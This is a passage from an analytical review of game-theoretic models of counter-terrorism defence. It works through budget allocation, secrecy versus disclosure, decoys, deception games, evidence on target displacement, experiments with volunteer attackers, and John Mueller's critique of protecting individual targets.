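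With a limited budget, the defender may leave an asset bare. Let p = exp(−x) again, and let ρ stand for p_A/p_D. For a budget C, the expected loss is

e^(−C/2) × (5ρ^(3/2) + 3ρ^(−1/2) − 1.5ρ^(1/2)),

which is lowest at ρ = ½. The defender should therefore spend on A alone until a strike there is half as likely to succeed as one on D, which takes 0.69, and then divide any further money equally. D gets nothing if the budget is below 0.69. Under the equalising rule, which suits an attacker who shares the defender's values, D would get nothing until A had received 1.20. Uncertainty about the attacker therefore leads the defender to hedge, as Bier thought real governments would.

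With a budget of 1, the defender spends 0.85 on A and 0.15 on D. The expected damage from a strike is then 4.29 at A and 2.57 at D. Three quarters of the strikes fall on D, so the expected loss is 3.00. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024) proves a similar result for a model in which the attacker's values vary continuously. If the defender protects both sites, the attacker is more likely to strike the one where the defender expects to lose less. Frequent small attacks can therefore be a sign that the defence is working.

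### Separate owners and large numbers of targets

Assets often have different owners, each of whom would like the attacker to go elsewhere. Suppose two identical buildings are worth 10 each to their owners, a unit of protection costs 1, and the attacker's gains have the same distribution as before. A single owner of both would choose the spending x on each building to minimise 10p + 2x, where p is the chance that an attack succeeds. That owner would spend 1.61 on each, which cuts p to 0.2 and makes the total cost, including the expected loss, 5.22. Separate owners would each spend 2.30, which cuts p to 0.1 but raises the total to 5.61. Half of each owner's benefit from the last unit of protection comes from pushing attacks towards the other building, which does not reduce the owners' combined loss.

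The waste grows with the number of buildings. A single owner of ten would protect none of them, because the attacker would choose any given building only one time in ten, and a unit of protection would save no more than it cost. The owner's expected loss is 10. Ten separate owners would still spend 2.30 each, for a total cost of 24 including an expected loss of 1. Bier observes that this total can grow without limit as the number of assets rises, and concludes that a defender can't hope to protect many individual assets and should invest only if a few are much more likely to be attacked than the rest.

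An insurer who covers many buildings has little reason to pay for measures that move an attack from one to another, so insurance could discourage such measures, although critics worry that insured owners will neglect security. Bier gives the example of a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but that only owners of buildings with more than 100 storeys can afford. If attackers moved to buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest would benefit but society would gain almost nothing. Gan, Elkind and colleagues study another remedy, in which several defenders pool their resources and allocate them jointly.

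Owners can also spend too little. Keeping a virus off one computer protects the machines that computer would have infected, so each owner is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. Separate owners tend to spend too much when protection diverts the threat to someone else, and too little when it stops the threat from spreading.

The attacker in these examples always strikes something. Suppose instead that an attacker strikes only if the strike is worth at least K. To deter every possible attacker from ten identical buildings, the owner has to bring the chance of success at each down to K. If K is 0.3, this costs 12.0, more than the 10 at stake, and the owner should protect almost nothing. If K is 0.5, complete deterrence costs 6.9 and is worth buying. If K is 0.9, it costs only 1.1. Spending therefore rises and then falls as K increases. Bier suggests that the September 11 attacks revealed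 a lower K than Americans had assumed, which would explain why spending rose so sharply afterwards. When targets are too numerous to protect, Bier recommends raising K, through better intelligence or by giving potential attackers more to lose.

### Where the defender's beliefs come from

The defender needs a probability distribution for the attacker's values, but intelligence analysts rarely think in terms of probability distributions. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, ask experts only for rankings. An expert lists the most and least attractive targets among ten American urban areas. The analyst then works out which weights on property loss, population and other attributes would lead an attacker to rank the cities that way. Another attribute represents anything that matters to the attacker but is unknown to the defender.

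One of the study's two experts ranked Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Houston and Boston highest and Philadelphia lowest. When the model included only property loss and population, it assigned 40 percent of the weight to the unknown attribute, and gave Houston modest funding and Philadelphia a relatively large amount. Adding air departures and bridge traffic cut the unknown share to 18 percent and made the funding match the ranking much better. A large unknown share is thus a useful warning that the analyst has left something out. Because the experts were hypothetical, the study demonstrates a method and is not evidence of what terrorists want.

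Learning what kind of attacker it faces may help a government more than learning the attacker's values. Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist’s Private Information in Government’s Defensive Resource Allocation*, consider two kinds. A strategic attacker shares the government's values and responds to its defences. A nonstrategic attacker has a fixed target, though the defence may affect how much effort the attack involves. The government should spread its budget to level the expected damage if the attacker is strategic, and concentrate on a few targets if not. They found that knowing which kind of attacker it faces is worth more to the government than knowing a nonstrategic attacker's favourite target. Both kinds of knowledge lose their value when the budget is large enough.

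The defender may also be uncertain about the attacker's resources. *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) models the chance of a successful attack as depending on both sides' effort. The defender's effort first rises and then falls as the attacker's resources grow. If the attacker has plenty of resources and a small advantage in effort nearly decides the outcome, a defender with two equivalent assets should protect neither.

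### Whether to show the defence

Bier and her co-authors concluded that the defender does better with a public defence than with a secret one, because it can always publish the allocation it would have chosen in secret and may find a better one. Committing to probabilities helps the defender for the same reason.

The gain from making the defence public can be small. In the example of A and D with a budget of 1, the best secret allocation puts 0.72 on A and 0.28 on D, for an expected loss of 3.10, compared with 3.00 when the allocation is public. With a public allocation, the defender moves 0.12 from D to A to draw more attacks to D. If the allocation were secret, that move would reduce protection where it was most needed without changing the attacker's choice.

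This seems to conflict with the large gains from hidden placement, but those gains arose when the defender could not divide the protection. An example is a defender who has one guard who makes a strike worthless, instead of a budget, and the same uncertainty about the attacker's values.

| What the attacker sees | Chance that the guard is at A | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| the guard's position | 100% | 3.00 |
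| neither the position nor the odds | 68% | 2.31 |
| the odds but not the position | 73% | 2.28 |

Hiding the guard's position lowers the defender's expected loss by about 0.7, but hiding the odds as well raises it by about 0.02. The defender therefore does best to publish the odds and conceal where the guard is each day. If half a guard were half as effective as a whole one, the defender could hold the expected loss to 2.28 without hiding anything, by giving A 73 percent of the guard's effort. Bier makes the same point with air marshals. If an agency could put a fraction of a marshal on every flight, it might well do so openly, but since marshals can't be divided and there are too few for every flight, it should conceal which flights they are on.

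A public defence must also steer the attacker in a useful direction. If the defender has put complete protection on D and none on A, an attacker who sees this always strikes A, and the loss is 10. An attacker who knows nothing about the protection strikes A half the time, and the average loss is 5. Protection could also make a target more attractive to some attackers. Bier mentions computer hackers who take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, and terrorists who may find more publicity value in hitting the Pentagon than a soft target.

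Steering an attack also requires a good forecast of the attacker's values. In Bier's model the defender doesn't know those values but does know their correct distribution, so the plan is right on average. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the value of exposure and secrecy of defense system*, found that exposing the defence gives a considerable advantage only when the two sides value the targets similarly. When their values diverge, a secret defence is more robust to the defender's ignorance. According to Hausken, the economists Bernhardt and Polborn found that a country that values its targets about equally should conceal its defences and distribute them at random. The two findings are compatible, because a defender with targets of similar value gains little by steering an attack from one to another, and so gives up less by keeping its defences secret.

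Bier's argument also requires that the attacker learn nothing from the defence except how strong it is. Bier points out that this fails if the attacker wants to destroy whatever the defender values most but doesn't know what that is, because the attacker could find out by looking at what the defender protects. The defender might then keep the protection secret, or protect something worthless to mislead the attacker.

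### When protection reveals a weakness

Powell studied a defender who knows more than the attacker about how vulnerable the sites are. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but may also reveal the weakness and make an attack more likely.

Suppose two sites are worth 10 each and look alike from outside, and only the defender knows which one is weak. Without protection, a strike succeeds with probability 0.8 at the weak site and 0.4 at the strong one. The defender has one unit of protection to divide between them. It can always put the whole unit on the weak site, which reveals that site to the attacker, or always split the unit evenly, so that the attacker has to guess.

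| What a whole unit takes off the chance of success | Loss if the defender spends it all on the weak site | Loss if the defender splits it evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 at either site | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 at the weak site, 0.2 at the strong one | 7.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.4 at the weak site, 0.1 at the strong one | 4.00 | 4.75 |

In the first row, every unit lowers the average chance of success by the same amount, whichever site it protects. An attacker who has to guess gets only that average chance, while one who knows which site is weak gets the larger of the two. Concealment is therefore at least as good as protecting the weak site, and it is better unless the defender has enough units to make the weak site as safe as the strong one. If the weak site is also harder to protect, as in the second row, the case for protecting it is weaker still. In the third row, protecting the weak site reduces the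 attacker's chance so much that the defender should do it even though it reveals which site is weak.

Powell proved a general version of this in a *signalling game*, in which one side's action may reveal what it knows. If the next dollar does no more good at a more vulnerable site than at a less vulnerable one, secrecy generally matters more to the defender than vulnerability. The defender then *pools*, allocating the money the same way whatever the true vulnerabilities are. If the next dollar does more good at the more vulnerable site, vulnerability may matter more.

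Pooling survives in the example only if the attacker doesn't always assume that the better-protected site is the weak one. Otherwise, the defender could spend more on the strong site and draw the strike there. An attacker who expects this bluff stays unsure and strikes each site half the time, so the defender gains nothing by departing from the even split. In the third row, the defender gains by departing from it even if the attacker correctly identifies the weak site, because both sites end up at 0.4.

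Powell's result could be used to defend spending by formula, which Bier criticised, because an attacker learns nothing about where the weaknesses are from equal shares. But this justifies equal shares only among sites that look equally attractive from outside, and attackers already know that New York is a more valuable target than a small town.

*Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) found that well-protected computer systems can deter attackers by signalling how well protected they are, because attackers who want money prefer easier targets. But if strong sites can easily prove their strength, sites that offer no proof look weak. A defender who owns both kinds therefore has reason to be cautious about advertising the strength of the strong ones.

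### Decoys and disguised guards

A decoy makes the attacker unsure which target is real. Computer security staff use *honeypots*, machines that appear to hold valuable data but don't. In 2009 Gregory Levitin and Kjell Hausken studied the general case of false targets that an attacker can't tell from the real one.

Suppose a defender has one real asset worth 10, and the attacker has one strike. With k perfect decoys, the attacker finds the asset with probability 1/(k + 1), even if the attacker knows how many decoys there are. The first decoy halves the expected loss, as 0.69 units of protection would. The tenth reduces the remaining loss by only 9 percent. If each decoy costs 0.2 and the defender has 2 to spend, four decoys and 1.2 units of hidden protection on the real asset reduce the expected loss to 0.60. Spending all 2 on protection would leave it at 1.35.

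This plan fails if the attacker can see the protection, because the one guarded target among five is obviously the real one. To hide the real target, the defender would have to guard the decoys equally, and its best choice would then be to buy ten decoys and no protection, for a loss of 0.91. Decoys would be worth even less against an attacker with several strikes or a cheap way to test a target before striking.

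Disguising the guards conceals how strong the defender is. *Strategic Information Revelation and Commitment in Security Games*, by Guo, An and colleagues, starts from the practice of mixing uniformed and plain-clothes police, which the standard theory of commitment cannot explain. In their example, a police station has one or two patrol units, with equal probability, and two districts to protect. The attacker gains 8 in district A if it is unguarded and loses 4 if it is guarded. In district B, the attacker gains 6 or loses 2. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker must strike.

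If the station reveals its strength, it loses 2 on average with one unit and gains 2 with two. If it always shows only one unit, disguising the other when it has two, the attacker can't tell weak days from strong ones. The station still loses 2 on a weak day but gains 2.8 on a strong one. An attacker who saw two units would choose B, where the penalty for failure is lower, but one who sees a single unit strikes A 40 percent of the time and incurs the higher penalty there on strong days.

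Guo and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games of this kind, disguise is always at least as good for the defender as public commitment. When the two sides' interests differ, commitment can be better. If the station loses only 4 instead of 8 from a successful strike on A, it would rather steer the attacker there. By announcing its odds, it can raise its score on weak days from −1 to 0. Guo and colleagues also give it a score of 4 on strong days, but this must be a mistake, since an attacker who saw both districts fully guarded would still choose B. The station can score 2.67 on those days by leaving A open one time in six, compared with 3 under disguise. Commitment is still better on average, by 1.33 to 1. In their experiments, the dividing line was close to zero-sum games, so a modest difference in interests may be enough to favour commitment.

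### Silence and false claims

In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) let the defender tell the truth about its spending, say nothing, or lie. They made truth the cheapest option, so the defender could benefit from secrecy or deception only through the effect on the attacker. Earlier work by Zhuang and Bier suggested that when truth is cheapest, a defender with no private information should always be truthful. The 2010 model therefore has two types of defender, and only the defender knows its own type.

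In one example, the defender protects a target worth 20 to both sides over two periods. In each period it chooses between police patrols, which work only in that period, and lasting works such as barriers, which keep half their effect into the next. A strike is worth 6.7 to the attacker against patrols and 10 against new works, before subtracting 8 for launching it. One defender in ten loses an extra 4 by using patrols, perhaps because the public dislikes them.

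The tenth type builds the works but announces patrols, a lie that costs it 2. An attacker who hears of patrols expects to gain 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 7 from a strike, which is less than the strike costs, and so stays away. If the defender had told the truth about the works, it would have been attacked, with an expected loss of 10. The attacker learns about the works in the second period, but by then the old and new works together have cut the gain from a strike to 8, which is no more than the strike costs.

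The lie succeeds because most defenders who announce patrols have them. If more than 40 percent of such announcements were false, a strike would be worth more than 8 on average and the attacker would ignore them. The lie also works only if the cost of a strike in the first period is between 7 and 10. Below 7, the attacker strikes whatever the defender claims, and above 10, the defender can deter a strike by telling the truth.

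The paper's case for silence is less convincing. In another example, patrols are unusually effective for one defender in ten, and a strike costs the attacker 4. Zhuang and colleagues report an equilibrium in which the strong defender pays 1 to say nothing in the first period, while the ordinary defender tells the truth. The attacker takes silence as a sign of strength and leaves the silent defender alone in the second period. But by the paper's figures, an ordinary defender who also stayed silent would pay 1 to avoid a later loss of 6, so ordinary defenders would copy the silence and it would stop being a sign of strength. Zhuang and colleagues do allow for such copying when a strike costs the attacker 6. In that case, the ordinary defender stays silent a third of the time, and the attacker usually strikes a silent defender anyway.

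One paper found that equilibria with secrecy or deception were rare in its model, although both are common in practice. It suggests this may be partly because game theory assumes fully rational players who share a great deal of common knowledge, and it proposes studying defenders who face less rational attackers.

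## Whether attackers behave as the model says

The attacker in these games looks at the defences, works out which undefended target would be the most damaging to hit, and strikes it. Researchers have compared this model with records of terrorist attacks and with experiments in which volunteers play the attacker. The records are most useful for checking whether attackers switch targets when defences improve, and the experiments for checking how well people compare targets when told the defences. There is much less evidence on how closely real attackers study defences beforehand, so the main reason to assume full observation is still prudence.

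### Attackers who change targets

After a series of hijackings in the 1960s and early 1970s, American airports installed metal detectors and began to screen passengers. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to see what terrorists did instead. Their model predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all kinds, and includes a variable that switches on when a policy begins, so it can detect a rise in one kind of attack that accompanies a fall in another.

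Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, rose. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. According to the US National Science Foundation, the additional victims were officials and military personnel outside the protected compounds.

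A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley pooled five studies to estimate the airport effect. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, the review found about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, but no statistically significant effect on attacks overall.

These figures look like almost complete displacement, but the evidence is thin. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they are not independent tests, and other attacks may have increased in those years for reasons unrelated to airports. The reviewers searched more than 20,000 documents and found only seven sound evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure. Their conclusion on embassies was less favourable than the NSF's account. According to a summary by the government department Public Safety Canada,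 they found that fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats did not appear to reduce attacks on them. The difference may come from whether an assassination outside the compound counts as an attack on the same target.

The number of attacks is also a poor measure of what the defender gains. In the five-asset example, protecting A moves the attack to B and reduces the loss from 10 to 8, but a study that counted attacks would find no effect because there is still one attack. A hijacking endangers more people than most kidnappings, so even if one kidnapping replaced each hijacking, the result could still have been an improvement.

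Brandt and Sandler (2010), in *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, grouped attacks by type of victim (officials, the military, businesses and private parties) instead of type of attack. In their changepoint model, attacks on each type of victim arrive at random around an average rate, which can jump at dates estimated from the data. They concluded that terrorists had changed their choice of target as some targets became harder to hit. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, describe the change as a move from better-defended government and military targets to businesses and private individuals. But Brandt and Sandler also found that terrorists' tastes and sponsors had changed over the period, and their method is better at dating a shift than at separating these causes.

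Criminologists have found less displacement. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, compared attacks before and after three protective measures and found that the measures worked, in most cases without pushing terrorists towards other targets, weapons or kinds of attack. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested the idea that tighter security in the United States after September 11 would send attackers to American targets abroad, and the data did not support it. Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) compared the places and dates of attacks from 1999 to 2011 with the progress of the West Bank barrier, which Israel began building in sections in 2002. The barrier and the security work around it reduced suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths, with little if any apparent displacement.

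Some of this disagreement arises because the measures protected different things. Metal detectors protect aeroplanes but do not make kidnapping harder. A barrier protects every site behind it, so in the model it need not divert attacks from one of those sites to another. The result for American targets abroad is harder to reconcile with the simplest game, because an attacker with a fixed number of strikes should have used them elsewhere. A game in which the attacker can give up when strikes become too expensive would fit better. *Reducing the anticipated benefits or likelihood of success of an attack* (2012), from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, similarly concluded from the earlier studies that some defences reduce terrorism and others only move it.

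Attackers may also respond by making each attack deadlier. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23 percent before October 2001 to about 64 percent afterwards. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was 18 percentage points instead of 41. Much of the rise therefore came from those two wars, and the share would also rise if attackers just stopped making minor attacks.

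None of these studies tests whether terrorists carry out careful surveillance, because metal detectors and walls are easy to see without it.

### Volunteers as attackers

For *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) built an online game modelled on Los Angeles airport. The player sees eight gates, three of which have guards, and chooses one to open. For each gate, the screen shows the chance that it has a guard, the prize for opening it if it does not, and the penalty if it does. The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and they earned 50 cents plus a cent for each point.

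On average, 67 percent of the players did not choose the gate with the highest expected payoff, compared with 87.5 percent if they had guessed. This figure probably understates how well people compare targets, because a good random defence makes several targets almost equally attractive, and an attacker who picks the wrong one loses very little. About 65 percent of the players chose a gate that was close enough to the best under an earlier model that allows for small mistakes.

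A mistake that costs the attacker little can still cost the defender a lot. Yang and colleagues therefore planned for a *quantal response*, in which the attacker strikes better targets more often but not always. If U_i is the attacker's expected payoff from target i, the chance of a strike there is

q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j).

With λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. Yang and colleagues used λ values of 0.55 and 0.76.

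An attacker's mistakes can hurt a plan that relies on steering the attack. In the earlier example, the defender values the two assets at 10 and 1, and the attacker values them at 6 and 5. With one guard, announcing odds of 0.55 for the first asset and 0.45 for the second sends a perfect attacker to the second, for an expected loss of 0.55. An attacker with λ = 0.76 barely distinguishes the payoff of 2.75 at the second asset from 2.70 at the first, so it strikes the first 49 percent of the time and causes an expected loss of 2.49. The best odds against this attacker put the guard at the first asset 86 percent of the time, for a loss of 0.90, hardly better than the 0.91 that the cautious plan guarantees against anyone. In the zero-sum game with one hidden protection for the five assets, the mistakes help the defender, because this attacker would sometimes strike D or E, and the expected loss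 would be 4.92 instead of 5.11.

In the experiments, allowing for attackers' mistakes helped more than in the two-asset example. Yang and colleagues compared ten defences in seven games with different prizes and penalties. The defences built on quantal response scored significantly higher than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in six of the seven games, and higher than the minimax plan in all seven. As expected, the minimax plan generally gave the steadiest results and the best worst case, but its average was lower.

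Players also liked lightly guarded gates even when the prize was small. In one game, a gate had a prize of only 1 and a penalty of 10, and two of the rival defences guarded it no more than one time in twenty because it seemed unattractive. About 10 percent of players opened it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points when no guard was there. In another experiment, with 80 players, Yang and colleagues gave extra weight to the least guarded gate in their model of the attacker. The new defence did significantly better in two of four games, both of which were games where the defender had a lot to lose at that gate.

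A defender who fits a model to the attacker is vulnerable if the model is wrong. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues therefore propose MATCH, a method that does not use such a model. For every point the attacker gives up by not choosing the best target, MATCH limits the defender's loss to a set number of points. It did better than the quantal-response defence in a comparison over more than 100 games.

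Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replied with a new model of the attacker and experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games. In place of the expected payoff, their model uses a simple weighted sum. From 33 players they estimated the attraction of a target as

−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (prize) + 0.15 × (penalty),

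where the penalty is a negative number. On these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points puts people off as much as cutting the prize by 2.7 points, and the prize matters about two and a half times as much as the penalty. In 100 other games, the model's predictions fitted the players' choices in 51 percent of cases, by a standard statistical test, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal response.

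Nguyen and colleagues then tested the defence built on this model against competing defences, using 22 games for each comparison. The counts in the table include only statistically significant differences.

| Attackers | Targets and guards | Rival defence | Fitted defence better | No clear difference | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 and 3 | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 and 3 | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
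| Intelligence experts | 8 and 3 | plan for a perfectly rational attacker | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Online workers | 24 and 9 | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, weights re-estimated | 24 and 9 | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They played better than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but were far from perfect. Even against them, a defence fitted to online workers did better than one that assumed no mistakes. Its advantage over MATCH was smaller. That advantage shrank again, to 5 games against 3, when Nguyen and colleagues improved MATCH with their own model of the attacker and tested it against online workers.

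These results probably overstate the advantage in a typical game, since half of the 22 games were ones where the competing defences differed most. The players knew the exact odds of meeting a guard, risked only a few cents and had no accomplices to consult. The experiments are good evidence that people who know the odds don't calculate expected payoffs exactly, but weaker evidence about how a group that spends months on one attack would behave.

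*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) trains a model of the attacker directly for the defender's score, so that accuracy counts most where errors would most reduce that score. The usual method is to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible and then plan a defence. On the records of Nguyen and colleagues, with 30 to 45 attacks for each game, the new method improved the defender's score significantly with 24 targets, while the improvement with 8 was borderline.

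*Beyond Best Response* (August 2026) applied quantal response to deception in computer networks. A defence that allowed for it did better than the standard plan, even when the simulated attacker's mistakes followed a different pattern from the one assumed. This is because the standard plan leaves several targets tied as the attacker's best choice, and errors in the defender's estimates do serious harm only if they change which of those targets the attacker strikes. The gains were modest, and the simulations took their values of λ from the earlier experiments with people.

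An attacker may also depart from the model by caring about risk. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, cite studies which conclude that terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, avoid risk. This applies to the planners, who have few people and little money to waste, not to the individuals who carry out the attacks. Suppose an attacker gains 1 at one unguarded target or 2 at another, and loses 1 at either if it is guarded. If the guard is at the first target 40 percent of the time and at the second 60 percent, both are worth 0.2 on average. A planner who dislikes risk strikes the first, where success is more likely, and the defender may lose heavily if it counted on a strike at the second. Qian and colleagues proved that in a zero-sum game the attacker's attitude to risk does not change the defender's best plan.

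### Probabilities or an opponent

Analysts still disagree about whether to describe attackers by the probability of each attack or by what they want. The Department of Homeland Security has commonly estimated risk with a formula that is also used for floods. It multiplies the threat (the chance of an attack on a target), the vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and the consequence (the damage).

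The formula gives the wrong expected loss if the analyst holds the threat fixed while changing the defence. In the earlier example of A and D, halving the vulnerability of D raises the expected loss from 6.50 to 7.88 because more attacks go to A. If the threat to each asset is kept at 50 percent, the formula gives a loss of 5.75, so the protection looks worthwhile.

In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk for assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions, such as which disease agent to use. The assessment used a large event tree, a diagram of the steps in an attack with a probability for every branch. The committee recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American preparations and pursue their own aims. It also advised the department not to base decisions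 on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues replied that probabilistic analysis had a place alongside decision and game models, since no single method was likely to be enough for so new a subject.

*Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) reports criticism that game models assume terrorists have too much knowledge and computing ability, and that the models often lead the defender to protect against only the few worst attacks, with too little hedging.

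*Adversarial risk analysis*, published by David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks in 2009, combines the two approaches. The defender keeps probabilities for the attacker's choice but derives them from a model of the attacker's decision. For each possible defence, the defender repeatedly draws values and beliefs that the attacker might have, and works out which target that attacker would strike. The share of draws that lead to each target is its threat, which changes with the defence. When the attacker sees the defence, this comes close to Bier's calculation for A and D. When neither side sees the other's choice, the method differs more from standard game theory, which involves finding an equilibrium and requires each side to know a good deal about the other's reasoning. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the defender's own beliefs about the attacker, but its results are no better than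 those beliefs, and there are few data to check them against.

Shan and Zhuang take a simpler middle position. With probability q the attacker is strategic, and strikes wherever the expected damage is greatest. Otherwise the attacker strikes target i with a fixed probability h_i, whatever the defence. For a certain attack, the defender's expected loss is

q × max_i (p_i v_i) + (1 − q) × Σ h_i p_i v_i.

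One study applied this kind of game to 47 American urban areas. Its estimates of expected property loss ranged from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno, with Chicago at $115 million. The budget was $675 million, the total the federal government gave these areas in 2004. In one version, each $100 million spent on an area cuts the chance of a successful attack there by 63 percent, and a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago.

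| Plan | Expected loss from the non-strategic attacker | Expected loss from the strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise the damage at the top six areas | about $21 million | about $21 million |
| Protect only New York and Chicago | $7.5 million | $57 million |

The second plan leaves San Francisco open, and a strategic attacker strikes there. The first, the minimax plan, does better on average unless the chance that the attacker is non-strategic is above 73 percent. This threshold was between 73 and 100 percent in the other settings that Shan and Zhuang tried at this budget. It stayed above 58 percent for every budget up to $2 billion, although they acknowledge extreme cases where it falls below half. A defender who has no idea which kind of attacker to expect would therefore usually do better to plan for a strategic one.

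This gives some reassurance about assuming a strategic attacker, but how much depends on the kind of non-strategic attacker considered. Shan and Zhuang's main non-strategic attacker still prefers the most valuable areas. The experiments suggest another kind of attacker, who responds to defences but makes mistakes, and Shan and Zhuang's mixture of attackers does not include this kind.

The same figures make the actual grants look poorly allocated. New York received $47 million, or 7 percent of the money, but accounted for 52 percent of the expected losses. On the assumptions above, a strategic attacker could have done expected damage of about $258 million there, twelve times the figure for the minimax plan. This comparison depends on the assumption that money given to a city protects all of it.

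### Mueller's case against protection

The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* (2010) that protecting particular targets is seldom worthwhile because there are so many. The United States has about five million commercial buildings, and anyone who wants to kill people can find a crowd almost anywhere. Terrorists are few and mostly incompetent, and they often choose a target because it is nearby. A man who planned to bomb a shopping mall in Rockford, Illinois, picked it for that reason, and traded two used stereo speakers to an FBI informant for fake grenades. For nearly every building, protection only reduces a risk that was already tiny.

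If attackers notice the protection, they can attack something else. The federal government had drawn up a list of about 200 important bridges to protect. Attackers who found all of them secure could still choose from about 590,000 highway overpasses, and destroying a busy interchange might do more harm than destroying one of the 200.

Taken literally, random choice and displacement contradict each other, since attackers who choose at random do not switch targets when one gains protection. But Mueller's conclusion follows from either assumption. Suppose there is one attack a year, on a building chosen at random from the five million, and it does $1 billion of damage. Completely protecting one building then saves an average of $200 a year. If the attacker is instead strategic and many buildings are equally valuable, protecting one saves nothing, just as the first protection saved nothing when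 A and B were both worth 10. Mueller therefore asks planners to compare every protective measure with doing nothing and using the money to rebuild and compensate victims if an attack comes.

Mueller also counts the harm and expense of protection. Delays at airports lead some passengers to drive short distances instead of flying, which may cause 400 or more extra road deaths a year in the United States. Another estimate that Mueller cites is that increased homeland security spending costs between $63 million and $630 million for each life saved, when regulators normally accept about $7.5 million. Mathews and Lowenberg report a separate estimate that the increase in counter-terrorism spending in 2002 and 2003 returned five to eight cents on the dollar. These calculations depend mostly on how rare attacks are, not on how attackers choose. The simplest game ignores that rarity by assuming that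 an attack will come.

The field studies are most relevant to displacement. The work on metal detectors supports Mueller's view that attackers move to other targets, while the work on the West Bank barrier and on security after September 11 suggests that they often don't move, or not fully. Attackers who do move may cause less harm. Mueller mentions suicide bombers in Israel who found shopping malls well guarded and blew themselves up in the street instead. Israeli officials counted that as a gain because fewer people died, though Mueller doubts that a mall, where people are spread out, is a better target than a crowded pavement.

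The claim that attackers choose almost at random fits some terrorists better than others. *Trajectories of Terrorism*, a study of foreign groups that targeted the United States between 1970 and 2004, reports that terrorists tend to strike close to their base, much as ordinary criminals do. That supports Mueller's point about convenience. But attacks further from the base were deadlier, so the attacks that matter most to a defender may be those that took the most planning. Mueller accepts that the September 11 hijackers were patient and careful, but regards them as exceptions. A defender has to give such exceptions more weight when trying to limit the worst loss than when trying to limit the average loss.

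The evidence least supports the idea that there is always another target just as good. Shan and Zhuang's estimates for New York and Fresno differ by a factor of about 2,000. But New York has thousands of similar buildings, so guarding one achieves little. The gain from protection depends on whether it covers everything of similar value, which is also why the third protection saved the most in the five-asset example.

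By the same logic, Mueller makes exceptions for nuclear plants, the few major ports, a handful of national symbols and perhaps passenger airliners, because each group is small enough to protect as a whole and its loss would be unusually serious. Mueller also leaves policing out of the argument. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) separates defensive measures from proactive ones such as capturing terrorists, which, like border defence, protect every target at once. Airport screening in the 1970s covered nearly a whole group of targets, and hijackings fell. It is still unknown whether the kidnappings and assassinations that followed did less harm than the hijackings would have done, because the studies counted attacks, not losses.
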